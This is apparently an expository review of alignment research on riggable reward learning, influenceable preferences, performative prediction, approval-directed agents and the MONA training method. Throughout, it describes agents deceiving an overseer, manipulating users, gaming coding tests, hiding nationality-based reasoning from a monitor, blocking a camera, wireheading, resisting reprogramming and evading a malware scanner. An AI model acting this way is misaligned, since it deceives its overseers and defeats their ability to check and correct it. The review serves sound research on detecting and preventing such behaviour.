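If its learning process is unriggable, an agent that follows its best policy will never choose a plan that is certain to be worse than another by every reward function it is considering, but a riggable agent may. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, and that the child knows the parents disagree. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to a sacrifice like this under some relabelling of its reward functions.

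### Coherent forecasts under every plan

Unriggability requires the expected reward function to be a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, as with estimates in Bayesian statistics. But this must hold under every policy, with the same starting value for each, which coherence does not require.

In the example of the child with disagreeing parents, a child who plans to ask the mother is certain from the start of ending up with the banker reward and stays certain, while one who plans to ask the father is just as certain of the doctor reward. Neither plan lets a bookmaker guarantee a profit from the child's bets, so both sets of forecasts are coherent by de Finetti's test. The forecasts start from different values only because the plans differ.

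Coherence does prevent the agent from rigging its beliefs by fooling itself. Suppose the drinks agent knows that everyone answers "tea" to the leading question, but updates on the answer as if it had asked a neutral question. Its probability that the person wants tea would then be certain to rise from 0.6 to 0.93, and a coherent agent can't know in advance that its probability will rise.

On the predictive reading, the reward posterior represents forecasts of a long series of human responses. If these are the responses people will actually give, an agent that can affect them can choose its own reward. A defender of this reading can avoid the problem by appealing instead to the person's dispositions, meaning what the person would say in every situation the agent might create. If those dispositions were fixed before the agent acted, a reward calculated from them is uninfluenceable.

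The designers must then decide how to calculate it. The table for the drinks includes answers to both questions, so someone has to specify that the neutral question counts. The table for the parents lists "banker" under the mother and "doctor" under the father, and nothing in it shows which parent is right. Critics of the predictive reading said forecasts could not determine which responses to trust, and here the agent's incentives depend on that choice.

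### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a general way to make learning uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy, and the agent's reward becomes whatever the learning process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward someone would have written if no one had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

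The researchers tested the method on a small grid. From the agent's starting position, the father is one step west, the mother two steps east, money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Collecting the money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Under the default policy the agent walks to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

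| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
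| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward changes only when it hears her answer, so it makes a pointless trip. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict the answer perfectly, but it avoids asking because it gains by never hearing it. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so it expects 4.9 for taking it, which is far more than a doctor could earn.

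These are small, artificial problems, and the experimenters chose the default policy that defined the right answer. With a real person, a designer would have to justify the choice of default, and the agent would have to estimate what the person would have said under it. Once the agent has done something else, nobody can observe that response. A follower of de Finetti could treat the estimate as a bet that is cancelled if the agent departs from the default, but the agent would be relying on that bet to decide what to do.

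Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Designers who expect to have made mistakes, and so want to be able to keep correcting the agent, may therefore have to give up some protection against manipulation. In an assistance game, the person can correct the agent's beliefs about θ without giving up this protection, but not its response model or the set of rewards it considers.

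### People whose wants change

In an assistance game, nothing the agent does changes the person's θ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by making the person's reward function part of the state of the world. At each step, the current state, the current reward function and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the next reward function. Two reward functions can then assign different rewards to the same event, and the model doesn't specify which one to use to evaluate it.

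In their central example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and gives the first one a reward of -100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one a reward of +100. If the AI maximises Bob's total reward, judged at each step by the values he holds then, the loss and the gain cancel out after two steps, and influencing him produces a net gain from the third step on. Bob ends up satisfied, but before this he wanted the AI never to influence him this way, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

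Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could have when people change.

| Who or what judges each step | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person at that moment | Rewards influence that makes people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards influencing Bob even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the later person miserable |
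| The person as they would have become without the AI | Can still reward harmful influence, and gives up on improving how people develop |
| The person at that moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward influence |
| One reward function that designers consider correct | Designers must pick it, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
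| Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what can go wrong when a person's initial preferences are used to judge everything that happens later. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, which gives him a reward of −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would approve.

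Shortening the AI's planning horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. An AI that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because people click on it now and the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to see that they will trust its recommendations less later.

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. The AI may adopt a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI picks one that no other policy can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies, because every other policy scores lower than doing nothing under one of his two reward functions.

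Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail with real people. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates running at first and comes to love it, so even a perfect forecast of Bob's responses at every stage would not settle which of his reward functions the AI should serve.

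They also remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to serve someone who changes. *Constructive Alignment* replies that their cautious proposal would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, and that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. As evidence of influence, it cites a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed.

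*Constructive Alignment* would limit how an AI system may change people, rather than try to avoid influencing them. One constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values. Another limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would object to the whole course of events. Bob the conspiracy theorist would probably not object, so protecting him depends largely on the paper's further constraints against manipulation and false belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies the question in populations rather than individual users, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

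### Choosing well and forecasting well

Bob's AI influences him because its objective depends on what he wants. An agent whose only objective is to forecast him correctly could also have a reason to influence him. Suppose designers score the drinks agent's forecasts with de Finetti's squared penalty and ignore what it serves. If it asks the neutral question and forecasts "tea" at 0.58, it expects a penalty of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. If it asks the leading question, it can forecast "tea" with certainty and incur no penalty. An agent whose objective is to serve the right drink prefers the neutral question, although the answer is harder to predict, because the answer helps it choose.

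Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide the expected error of such a prediction into two parts:

expected error = error under present conditions + change in error because the prediction alters conditions

A forecaster can lower the first part by learning more about the world as it is, and the second by steering the world towards conditions that suit its forecast.

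The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, equals the outcome it causes.

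*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected squared penalty, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10 per cent forecast, which would probably not be followed by a bank run.

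Often the best-scoring forecast isn't honest at all. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, supposes that an event has a probability p, and that announcing a forecast moves this probability a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. With the squared penalty and α below one half, the best forecast is

p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α), or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

Suppose p is 80 per cent and α is one quarter. An honest forecaster announces 80 per cent, which changes nothing, and expects a penalty of 0.16. A forecaster who follows the formula announces 95 per cent. The probability rises only to about 84 per cent, so the forecast is 11 points too high, but the expected penalty falls to 0.149 because the event is now easier to predict. Chan proves that in this model no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal unless the event is certain, impossible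 or exactly even. (A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best only by announcing their real opinion.)

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. To see how large the errors are, they generated random problems with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them for the squared penalty. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.100, about what results from overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of cases the distance was more than 0.138. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the honest fixed point was 0.152.

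For events with two outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome can build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But such a rule penalizes the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. Suppose a change in the forecast can move the probabilities by up to half as much, and the designers will tolerate an error of 0.01. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a small mistake near a probability of two thirds about 360 times as much as the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

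### Training towards a stable forecast

Designers can remove the reward for steering by changing what the forecaster optimises. At each step, they hold the outcome probabilities fixed at the values the last forecast produced, and the forecaster finds the best forecast for those values, without accounting for how its forecast could make the event easier to predict. In the example with p at 80 per cent and α at one quarter, a forecast of 95 per cent leads to an actual probability of 84 per cent. The next two forecasts are 84 and 81 per cent, and the series settles at 80.

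A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best response to the conditions it creates, and for strictly proper scores such a forecast is also honest. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that stable predictors are generally easier to find and verify, but that the predictor with the lowest error after all its effects is usually more desirable. That makes sense for a school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate so that it can help them. But an agent whose predictions are supposed to inform someone's decision may achieve the lowest error by steering the responses it predicts.

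Stability doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts just above 60 per cent and keeps revising its forecast in this way ends at 90 per cent, while one that starts just below 60 ends at 10. Both end up giving honest forecasts, and neither has tried to cause or prevent a run, but the starting forecast has determined how likely a run is.

Steering may also arise even if developers don't deliberately reward it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other ways this could happen. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select the systems with the best records, including some that achieved those records by steering. Or a system trained only on historical data might keep pursuing accuracy once its forecasts begin to affect events.

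### Forecasts for each possible action

An approval-directed agent needs a forecast of the overseer's rating for every action it might take. Forecasting each action separately avoids one problem, that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts by changing which action the agent takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. If a forecast of many infections leads a government to impose restrictions that prevent them, and a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, there may be no single forecast that would come true. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without restrictions and few with them.

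The forecaster can still gain by misreporting the chance that an action will be approved, so that the agent avoids that action. Hudson uses an example from 2010 work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, as do Boeken and colleagues, and it also fits Christiano's agent Arthur and overseer Hugh. Suppose Hugh would approve of an unusual action with probability 0.5 and a routine one with probability 0.25, and Arthur takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecasting program reports both probabilities honestly, Arthur takes the unusual action and the program's expected squared penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for the unusual action, Arthur takes the routine one and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers that the 0.2 was false, because Hugh never rates the unusual action.

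Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores add up to zero. If both are honest, each has an expected score of zero whichever action Arthur takes, because an easier prediction helps both equally. Suppose one reports 20 per cent for the unusual action and the other reports the true 50. Arthur acts on the more favourable forecast of each action, so he takes the unusual one. The liar's expected penalty is then 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, which gives them expected scores of −0.09 and 0.09. If both lie, either can raise its expected score by telling the truth.

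Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Hudson also trained neural networks on a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards, but less accurate overall, and the decisions stopped improving. With competition, both overall accuracy and the decisions kept improving. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The competing networks in the experiments could disagree, but no one has shown that the method works outside this simple setting.

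Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail even when every forecast is for a particular action, and they offer two other remedies. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out. This gives the forecaster the same interest as the decision-maker, but it requires the designers to specify how good each outcome is. Assistance games were developed because designers often can't do this.

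The other remedy removes the reward for easy predictions. The expected squared penalty for a forecast f of an event with true probability p is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures the error in the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Designers can estimate the second term from repeated outcomes and subtract it. Honest forecasts for the routine and unusual actions then both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering Arthur towards the routine one. It still loses nothing by lying about an action that Arthur doesn't take.

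That gap is easier to close for approval ratings than for most outcomes, because Hugh can rate an action that Arthur never took. If designers randomly select actions for Hugh to rate, without regard to the forecasts, the program can't hide a false forecast by steering Arthur elsewhere. But this protection fails if Arthur's actions change Hugh. If they lead him to approve of everything, he becomes very easy to predict, and his ratings of randomly selected actions would confirm the forecasts.

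## Judging plans by present or by future approval

An agent that could make its overseer approve of everything would gain from doing so only if the altered overseer then judged its work. Christiano's rule, to take the action with the highest predicted rating, can describe an agent with an incentive to alter its overseer or one without it, depending on whether the altered overseer gives the rating.

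### Morning and evening ratings

Suppose Arthur works for Hugh for ten days. Each morning Hugh rates the action Arthur proposes for that day, and he rates useful work 0.7. On the first day, Arthur could instead deceive Hugh so thoroughly that Hugh would rate everything afterwards 1. If asked beforehand, Hugh would rate that plan 0.

If Arthur maximises the total rating it will receive, it compares 10 × 0.7 = 7 for working with 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 for deceiving Hugh, so it deceives him. Deception gives the higher total in any job that lasts at least four days. If Arthur instead takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest that morning, it compares 0.7 with 0 and does the work. It may know that deception would bring nine perfect ratings, but they don't affect its choice.

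Looking only one day ahead does not guarantee this result. Suppose Hugh gives his rating in the evening, after the action has had its effect. If the agent has deceived him, he is glad of what happened and gives it a 1, so even an agent that cares only about the first day's rating does best by deceiving him.

| What Arthur maximises | Useful work | Deceiving Hugh on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- |
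| Total of ten morning ratings | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| The first morning's rating | 0.7 | 0 |
| The first evening's rating | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Christiano's plain-language version of the rule, on Arbital, works like the morning rating. It uses the rating Hugh would give before Arthur acts, so Arthur's action can't change the rating by influencing Hugh.

In the version that learns from examples, Hugh may enter his ratings later. Christiano compares this Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it expects to receive. Both eventually learn that the number that guides their choices is whatever someone will type in. But Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it picks the action with the highest predicted rating and does not plan for later ratings.

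He adds that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. This can cause trouble if Hugh enters ratings in the evening for every action, including those Arthur did not take. Suppose a deceived Hugh would rate the deception 1 and the work it replaced 0.7. If Arthur expects to work, it predicts 0.7 for working and 0 for deceiving, so it works. If it expects to deceive Hugh, it predicts 0.7 for working and 1 for deceiving, so it deceives him. Either expectation makes itself come true. Arthur never compares the two outcomes, so it isn't steering towards deception, but the rule permits deception. Designers can prevent this by defining the rating as the one Hugh would have given before the action.

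### Agents that could change their own goals

Designers face a simpler form of this problem when an agent can tamper with its own reward. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Such an agent has reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward, a behaviour AI researchers call wireheading.

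A cleaning robot has a scoring program that counts clean rooms. In a day it can clean five rooms, or it can rewrite the program to always return 1,000 and then stand still. If it maximises the number the program will return, it compares 5 with 1,000 and rewrites the program. If it instead predicts the state of the rooms and scores that state with its current program, it compares 5 with 0 and cleans. The robot must also foresee that it would stop cleaning after the rewrite. If it assumed it would carry on cleaning, both plans would score 5 and it would have no reason to leave the program alone.

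Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, uses the term "observation-utility agents" for agents that evaluate plans with their current scoring program. The idea goes back through Dewey to Nick Hay in 2005. Demski counts assistance games as an example, since the current program can include uncertainty about what a person wants. But the program still needs some definition of how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition measures. Demski calls tampering with the reward the easy problem of wireheading, and manipulating the person the hard one. Observation-utility agents avoid the easy problem by evaluating plans with their current program. Approval-directed agents are meant to avoid the hard problem in the same way, by having the person as they are now judge the plans.

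The parallel no longer holds when the judge changes for ordinary reasons. If the robot's owner wants to reprogram it to wash windows, the robot has a reason to resist, because its current program gives a low score to a future with clean windows and dirty rooms. Arthur judges today's actions by today's Hugh and tomorrow's by tomorrow's, so if Hugh changes his mind overnight, Arthur follows him. But today's Hugh might approve of a plan that stops him from changing his mind later. Christiano says an approval-directed agent is as stable as its overseer, who can approve or disapprove of changes to how the agent makes decisions. He expected the overseer to become wiser while keeping the same values, and counted that as an advantage.

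### An overseer inside the machine

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn and plan somewhat like the human brain, took up Demski's parallel. He had always doubted that Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents would work well, but he thought the basic idea might work without them, because people sometimes behave like such agents.

In one example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, and he might even be confident that the trick would work. But when he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan feels bad to Alex now, even if the real Hugh would be pleased with him later, so he drops it.

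Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical mechanism in the brain that makes imagined approval pleasant in itself. He argues that it differs from planning to win approval, because people sometimes act on such pride when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He concedes that Alex might go through with the trick anyway. If Byrnes is right about the psychology, the example shows that a capable mind can judge its plans by present approval, but not how to build such a mind.

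Byrnes describes two difficulties, both of which Demski had raised more briefly. The first is that a real person cannot judge the machine's plans. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and Byrnes thinks a useful amount of work by the machine would probably require billions or trillions of judgements. The machine would also represent its plans in a form people could not read. It therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, whose judgements may come to differ from the person's.

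*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives an example of how this could happen even if nobody makes a labelling mistake. A program trained on labelled examples to recognise bridge-building might instead learn to recognise the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in that particular training set. That rule fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and further examples can't rule it out, because people have to label those too. Similarly, a stand-in for Hugh might learn what gets recorded as his rating instead of what he thinks. Demski suggests asking people to classify invented cases, including some set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The machine would then have to explain its picture of the world in terms people understand, which is a hard problem in itself.

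Byrnes also objects that the stand-in understands only what the person understands. He imagines a machine that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what that means, so a faithful copy of him can't judge the plan. An overseer who waited for the results could at least see whether the invention worked. Judging plans in advance removes the machine's incentive to manipulate him, but it also gives up that information.

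### Plans that fool the stand-in

A plan to deceive Hugh tomorrow gets a low score from a good stand-in for him. Carey objected that a powerful search could still find plans that the forecasts overrate. Other critics argue that an approval-directed agent would learn to look for such plans.

The critics compare two agents meant to produce diamonds. One aims to produce diamonds and uses an internal evaluator to estimate how many each plan would yield. The other aims to get a high estimate from the evaluator. Either may come across a plan that the evaluator overrates. But training has rewarded the second agent for high estimates, so it may also have learned to propose plans such as studying the evaluator's code for weaknesses. The critics think an approval-directed agent resembles the second agent, except that its evaluator predicts a rating instead of a number of diamonds.

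Defenders reply that an evaluator that considers the whole plan may notice that the plan is to trick it, and give it a low score. They add that any planner, including the one that wants diamonds, relies on some part of itself to catch bad plans. The critics answer that the two agents would generate different plans in the first place. That depends on what each agent's training rewarded. The defenders' strongest point is that the critics have not explained how training would produce an agent that wants diamonds, or one that wants what people actually value. Even so, an agent that has learned to look for its evaluator's mistakes needs a much better evaluator than one that has not.

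A reader asked Byrnes what would correct imagined approval that had drifted from what is good. Alex's idol might be long dead, or a cartoon character, and then nobody could tell Alex that he had misjudged what the idol would say. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning such machines and was interested in what the human case could teach about motivation. He also said that such pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval. The random consultations with Hugh that would test a machine's forecasts could correct some of its errors, but only about plans that Hugh can understand.

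### How MONA trains an agent

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, adds an overseer's estimate of future usefulness to each action's immediate reward and ignores the rewards of later steps. It only reinforces actions that scored highly in training, so the resulting network need not forecast the overseer's ratings. The experiments therefore test approval as a training signal, but they do not show how an agent would behave if it explicitly searched for the action with the highest predicted rating.

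Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. It gains nothing by preparing a deception whose benefits come later, but it can still gain by making the overseer think better of its current action.

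### Easy tests and hidden nationality

The coding experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote ten tests for each problem before writing the code. The model was already so good at these problems that training would have had little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained it on 649 problems and repeated the experiment ten times with each method.

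After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned a fixed answer. The MONA model sorted the list. Both models tried cheating strategies during training, but MONA did not reinforce them. MONA would still reward a cheat that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

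The loan experiment used invented data in which the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow alone could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that much, while the model with ordinary training scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality.

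The monitor that checked the summaries for nationality gave both models an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1, so it found almost nothing wrong with either. The researchers exposed the difference by changing only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the score of the model with ordinary training but did not affect the MONA model's score. One application came from a Welsh teacher whose income was $355 more than her expenses. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the model with ordinary training described the same finances more negatively.

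In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They suspect it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Arditi and co-authors also found hidden reasoning in a variant of the task with no monitor. A model can therefore learn to hide its reasons even if nobody penalises it for stating them.

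### The blocked camera

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent can score twice by blocking a camera. The game is played on a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The game ends if the camera sees a box go in.

This game is small enough for a program to calculate the best actions exactly, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps of reward the agent took into account. They based the approval on a calculation of how well an agent that pushed in only one box would do from each position. An agent that considered only one step did what they intended. As they lengthened this horizon, agents increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. But even with large errors, there was a somewhat longer horizon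 at which agents performed well without cheating.

In another experiment, a neural network that always cheated at first unlearned the cheating when trained with MONA. This is good evidence that MONA works by changing which behavior is rewarded, since this agent had already found the cheat. In further tests, agents needed up to three boxes to block the camera. When the cheat required more boxes, agents learned it only at longer horizons.

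None of the overseers in these experiments could change. The monitor was a fixed program, and the approval on the grid came from a fixed calculation. The agents could tamper with the evidence behind later rewards by writing easy tests or blocking a camera, but they could not flatter or persuade an overseer. The experiments therefore did not test whether MONA would stop an agent from changing Hugh over ten days. MONA's incentive analysis suggests that it would, provided Hugh rates each action before it affects him.

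### The cost of present approval

In theory, MONA need not sacrifice performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward the best possible agent would go on to collect, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose a better action than the expert would. An agent trained to imitate the expert perfectly would only match the expert's performance.

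Real overseers have limited foresight, so agents trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than agents with ordinary training. In the coding and loan experiments, ordinary agents earned the extra reward by cheating, so losing it did no harm. But MONA makes an agent perform worse when the reward measures the right thing, as in Go, and the best strategy is one that no overseer would have recommended.

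Farquhar and colleagues recommended monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix cheating. They expected cheating to become harder to detect and fix. In their example, an agent trained to earn money discovers that it can send emails with malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn this, since compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer.

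A short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent might complete the first part of a cheat because that part looks good by itself, and then be close enough to finish the rest. It might also have picked up aims elsewhere in its training that lead it to cheat even without a reward.

Designers can reduce this drawback by telling the overseer more about what the action will lead to, but this brings back some of the incentives that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the rating, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

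| How the overseer arrives at a rating | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | Very safe, but rules out plans they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Allows any step whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a betting market | May approve a step without knowing why it works |
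| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation | The agent may nudge them into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Ordinary training |

The main experiments used the overseer's prediction of how useful the action would be. If the overseer of the loan model relied on a betting market instead, traders might notice the hint about nationality and predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hint without knowing it was there. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decisions, and the cheating returned. That setup was close to finishing the task in a simulation. Like Hugh's evening rating, the copy's verdict came after the action had affected the judge.

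### A learned overseer

The learned approval that Heath tested in Camera Dropbox came from two simple programs, which learned from examples to estimate the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares the best result with learned approval to the results of ordinary training and of MONA using exact approval.

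| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended | Does neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data Google DeepMind released, so they confirm what the original runs found but do not replicate them. Heath ran the learned versions for 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly once for each setting, and none returned to frequent cheating. But an agent that fails 88 per cent of the time may be too unskilled to cheat. Heath suggests that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

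These two programs estimate how an overseer would judge an action, so they are closer to Byrnes's stand-in than anything in the original experiments. To find out whether an agent would exploit such a stand-in, researchers would have to train an agent skilled enough to find the stand-in's mistakes, and compare the learned ratings with exact ratings that the agent never saw.
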